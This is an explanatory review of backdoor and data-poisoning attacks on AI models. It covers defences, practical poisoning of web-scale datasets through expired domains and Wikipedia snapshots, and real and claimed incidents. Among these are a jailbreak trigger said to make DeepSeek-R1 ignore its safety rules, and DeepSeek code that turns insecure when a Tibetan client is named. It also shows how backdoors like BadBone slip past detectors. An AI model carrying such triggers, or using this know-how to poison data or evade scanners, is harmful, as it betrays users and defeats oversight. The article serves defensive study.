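In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues report that when a defender adds known backdoors to a model, its internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors move closer together. Training the model to give harmless answers then reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 4.41% across several tests. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) adds the defender's poison to a model's training instructions. A defensive poisoning rate of 1% brought the ASR close to zero for every type of trigger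 tested, but lower rates did not reliably stop the stronger triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to generate likely triggers and trains the suspect model to resist them.

With several attackers, the main difficulty is again that their goals may differ. Iwahana and colleagues' three backdoors all made the model answer harmful requests, and the defender knew this. When the defender's known backdoor instead made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove another that made the model answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several known backdoors with different goals and removing them together, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful. They have not tested this, nor have they tested their defence against an attacker who designs a backdoor to use a different internal route from the defender's.

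## Evidence from real datasets and released models

Outsiders could have cheaply put altered images into several datasets that developers download from the web, but there is little sign that anyone has done so to implant a backdoor. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider implanting a trigger in a deployed model through its training data, and most incidents that news reports call "poisoning" involve no trigger. However, current detection methods miss many backdoors, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

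### How much of a dataset an outsider could control

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. By then, some website owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone who buys a name can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of each dataset a buyer could have controlled for $1,000. The table shows six of the datasets, and its last column is the size multiplied by the share for sale.

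| Dataset | Year | Size | On expired domains | For sale at $1,000 | Pictures for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 610 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
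| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

The oldest datasets had the largest share of pictures on domains that were for sale, but the newer ones had far more such pictures in total. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Even on the day COYO-700M came out, a buyer could get domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for $1,000, because the publisher had taken nearly a year to collect the pictures.

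Buying an expired domain helps an attacker only if people still download the dataset's images from it. To test this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests without sending back any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" also reports tests on a private copy of LAION-400M. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, left the captions unchanged and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of attempts. In a second test, more than 90% of attempts made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe. Both attacks targeted specific pictures and used no trigger, so these are not success rates for a backdoor. Fixed captions would not prevent a backdoor, because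 an attacker who bought an expired domain could put a picture of a ship with a trigger patch at an address whose caption already mentions a bird.

Wikipedia text has a similar weakness. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a malicious edit that is present when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot even if editors revert it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Bans and limits on the number of edits would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

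### Fixes and their costs

A publisher can guard against later changes to the pictures by adding a cryptographic hash to each address, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The user recomputes the hash after downloading and discards any picture that doesn't match.

Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, who then added hashes to two versions of Conceptual Captions and four LAION datasets. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

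Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize or compress their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Rejecting every mismatch would remove 62% of the pictures still online. Some hashes still match after such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match them.

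Hashes also guarantee only that users receive the same pictures as the publisher did. A poisoned picture that was already online when the publisher compiled the list will match its hash, so an attacker with a popular website doesn't need an expired domain to supply backdoor images.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot for a day and including corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. They estimated that editors catch 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots. General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no moderators and no trusted original to compare with.

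### Real incidents without a trigger

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of NIST's taxonomy, describes three real poisoning cases. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than a day on Twitter because users had poisoned it through their conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter into letting later malicious emails through. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, which led to misclassifications of that family. All three systems kept learning from what users sent them, so attackers could poison them after release. None of the attackers is known to have implanted a trigger.

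More recent reports often use "poisoning" or "backdoor" for several different things:

| What happens | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns a trigger | Training examples or the training itself | When an input contains the trigger |
| A model file contains malicious code | Program code supplied with the model | When someone loads or runs the file |
| Activists spoil data for AI companies | Public text or pictures | In ordinary use, if a developer trains on them |
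| Propagandists write for AI models | Public web pages | When users ask about the subject |

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) separates tampering with a model's code from tampering with its parameters. Malicious code can steal data or take over a computer while the model's answers remain normal. The difference matters to defenders because ordinary security software can look for malicious code but cannot read a learned trigger from the parameters, which are a list of numbers. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* is less clear about this difference. It describes learned triggers and then refers to "real-world incidents" on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where people share models and code. Such incidents are evidence of learned backdoors only if someone altered the parameters.

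Some groups openly try to spoil the data that AI companies collect. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a "poison AI" movement that wants to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless, and warns of collateral damage. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers. In June 2026, posts falsely claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat the claim.

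The model may not have learned the false information, although AdNews presents this as a language model absorbing it. An AI search summary can draw on current web pages, and the false answer, about a supposed event in June, had disappeared by the time of the article in August. If the model had learned the claim in training, it would probably have needed more training or a special filter to stop repeating it.

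The same doubt applies to propaganda. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described attempts by the pro-Russian Pravda network to make AI models repeat its claims, and researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that popular chatbots cited the network's websites. But a chatbot that can reach a page can cite it even if its developer never trained on it. Propaganda of this kind is also meant to influence answers to ordinary questions, without any trigger.

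### Suspected triggers in released models

The reported case closest to an outsider's trigger in a deployed model involves DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that a prompt about Pliny's jailbreaks made the model ignore its safety rules, even when it had no internet access. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks on GitHub.

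Their evidence is the model's behaviour, without the training data or a confirmation from DeepSeek, and one of the two wrote the jailbreaks. The training data may have included ordinary articles about Pliny that led the model to comply when it saw the name, or the prompt may have worked like any other jailbreak. They could have tested this by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one. If only Pliny's name worked, the model had probably learned an association with it, though not necessarily from deliberately poisoned data. If the claim is true, the case would resemble a shared backdoor, since anyone who read about the prompt could use it.

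A similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max has weaker support. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that some observers attributed another of Pliny's jailbreaks to poisoned training data. Pliny said instead that the model's search tool had found instructions Pliny had put online months earlier. If so, the instructions reached the model while it was answering, not during training.

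CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes behaviour that looks more like a backdoor. When researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 a programming task without saying who the program was for, the code was secure. When they added that it was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the code exposed passwords or other secrets, handled users' data insecurely and did not run. But there is no evidence in this example that an outsider planted the behaviour, and the developer's own training on political subjects could have caused the association unintentionally.

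The size of the effect is also in doubt. *gersonkroiz's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses what appears to be a re-test by gersonkroiz. A commenter there looked at DeepSeek's answers to prompts without political details and judged that the model wrote very insecure code "all the time". If so, a few flawed programs for Tibetan customers are weak evidence of the supposed trigger, because the model may write equally flawed code without it.

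### What a lack of known cases can show

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset. Among domains hosting more than ten pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one that had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022, too many to check by hand. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

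This search makes it less likely that these two datasets had been poisoned on a large scale through expired domains by that date. It could easily have missed a small attack, which may be enough for a backdoor. It also could not find pictures that were already poisoned when the publisher compiled the list.

Finished models are also hard to check. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models that developers download and adapt to their own tasks. The backdoor works only after a developer adapts the model with a method called prompt learning, and only on inputs that contain the trigger. In one test before adaptation, the attack succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same rate as on a clean model. After adaptation, it succeeded close to 99% of the time on standard image tests.

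Researchers tried six published defences on the poisoned models. Neural Cleanse and ABS, a similar detector, rated all six models as clean. A third detector caught the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. One removal method suppressed the backdoor but left the model too inaccurate to use, and another left the backdoor in place. A clean result before a model is adapted is therefore weak evidence that the adapted model is clean.

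A simple calculation shows why detection rates matter so much. Suppose that a share $q$ of released models contain a backdoor, and that a scanner finds each backdoor with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. The chance that it finds nothing in $n$ randomly chosen models is

$$(1 - qd)^n$$

Let $q$ be the share of models that have a backdoor and $d$ the share of those backdoors that a scanner finds. If auditors scan 1,000 models and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that $qd$ is below about 0.3%. If the scanner finds 90% of backdoors, the upper limit on $q$ is about 0.33%. If it finds only 5%, the limit is about 6%, or 60 of the 1,000 models. The available scanners work best on backdoors with fixed outputs, so $d$ may be lowest for the backdoors most useful to attackers.

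Several other things could keep a real case from becoming public. Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. A triggered error may look like an ordinary mistake. An attacker may also implant a trigger and never use it, leaving no incident to investigate.

Cost is unlikely to stop attackers. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used ten poisoned examples to make a freely downloadable model write exploitable code. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. To harm anyone, an attacker would still have to persuade others to use the altered model. Attackers may also have easier options, such as putting malicious instructions in a web page that an AI system will read.

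The lack of confirmed cases suggests that backdoors have not often caused obvious damage, since investigators would probably have traced at least some of that damage to a backdoor. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors that are rare, subtle or unused. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* supports its warning to businesses with laboratory studies, including the one with 250 poisoned documents.

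### How officials rate the threat

In NIST's taxonomy, a passage on real attacks describes poisoning as difficult to carry out because the attacker needs some control over the training process. But in the chapter on generative models, which produce text or pictures, Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning may be practical because developers collect huge amounts of data from many sources and an attacker may need to alter only a small part.

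The two statements are compatible if the risk depends on where the data comes from. Outsiders have far more opportunities to poison the data of a company that trains on much of the public web than that of a bank that trains a classifier on its own records. In a presentation on the taxonomy, Vassilev put the risk from web data more strongly: "Large-scale poisoning is feasible!"

Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking downloaded data against hashes and keeping records of where data and models came from. They doubt that filtering can reliably find poison in a large collection of text, and they call protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem. They therefore also advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system and limit the damage its outputs can cause. For example, a company could prevent an AI agent from sending customer data to unknown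 addresses. This precaution works against any number of attackers, even if nobody suspects a backdoor or has found a trigger.

Other agencies also treat training data as a security matter. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, including some abroad, issued guidance on AI data security that describes data as a critical part of the AI supply chain. Neither this description nor NIST's taxonomy includes an estimate of how many released models contain backdoors.

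### Several attackers on one dataset

There is no comparable field evidence on several attackers implanting backdoors through the same dataset. Alex and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' results to argue that this could happen, but in their own tests they poisoned the data themselves. Many people could alter training data, since the pictures in LAION-400M came from about 5.6 million domains and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. This doesn't show how many have tried.

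Real attackers might also interfere with each other less than attackers in the experiments, because their data would not always reach the same model. Someone who buys an expired domain affects only later downloads, so if two developers download the same list a year apart, the attacker's pictures may reach only one of them. Only one person can own a domain at a time, so two buyers could not alter the same picture in the same download. On Wikipedia, however, one attacker could delete another's text before the snapshot is taken.

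In the known incidents with many participants, people mostly seem to have wanted similar results. Those who targeted Gmail's filter wanted malicious emails to get through, and the Reddit group's members spread the same false story. In their aims, they were more like attackers who share one backdoor than attackers who each want a different label. But they used no triggers, so these incidents cannot show whether independent backdoors would coexist or weaken each other in a deployed model.
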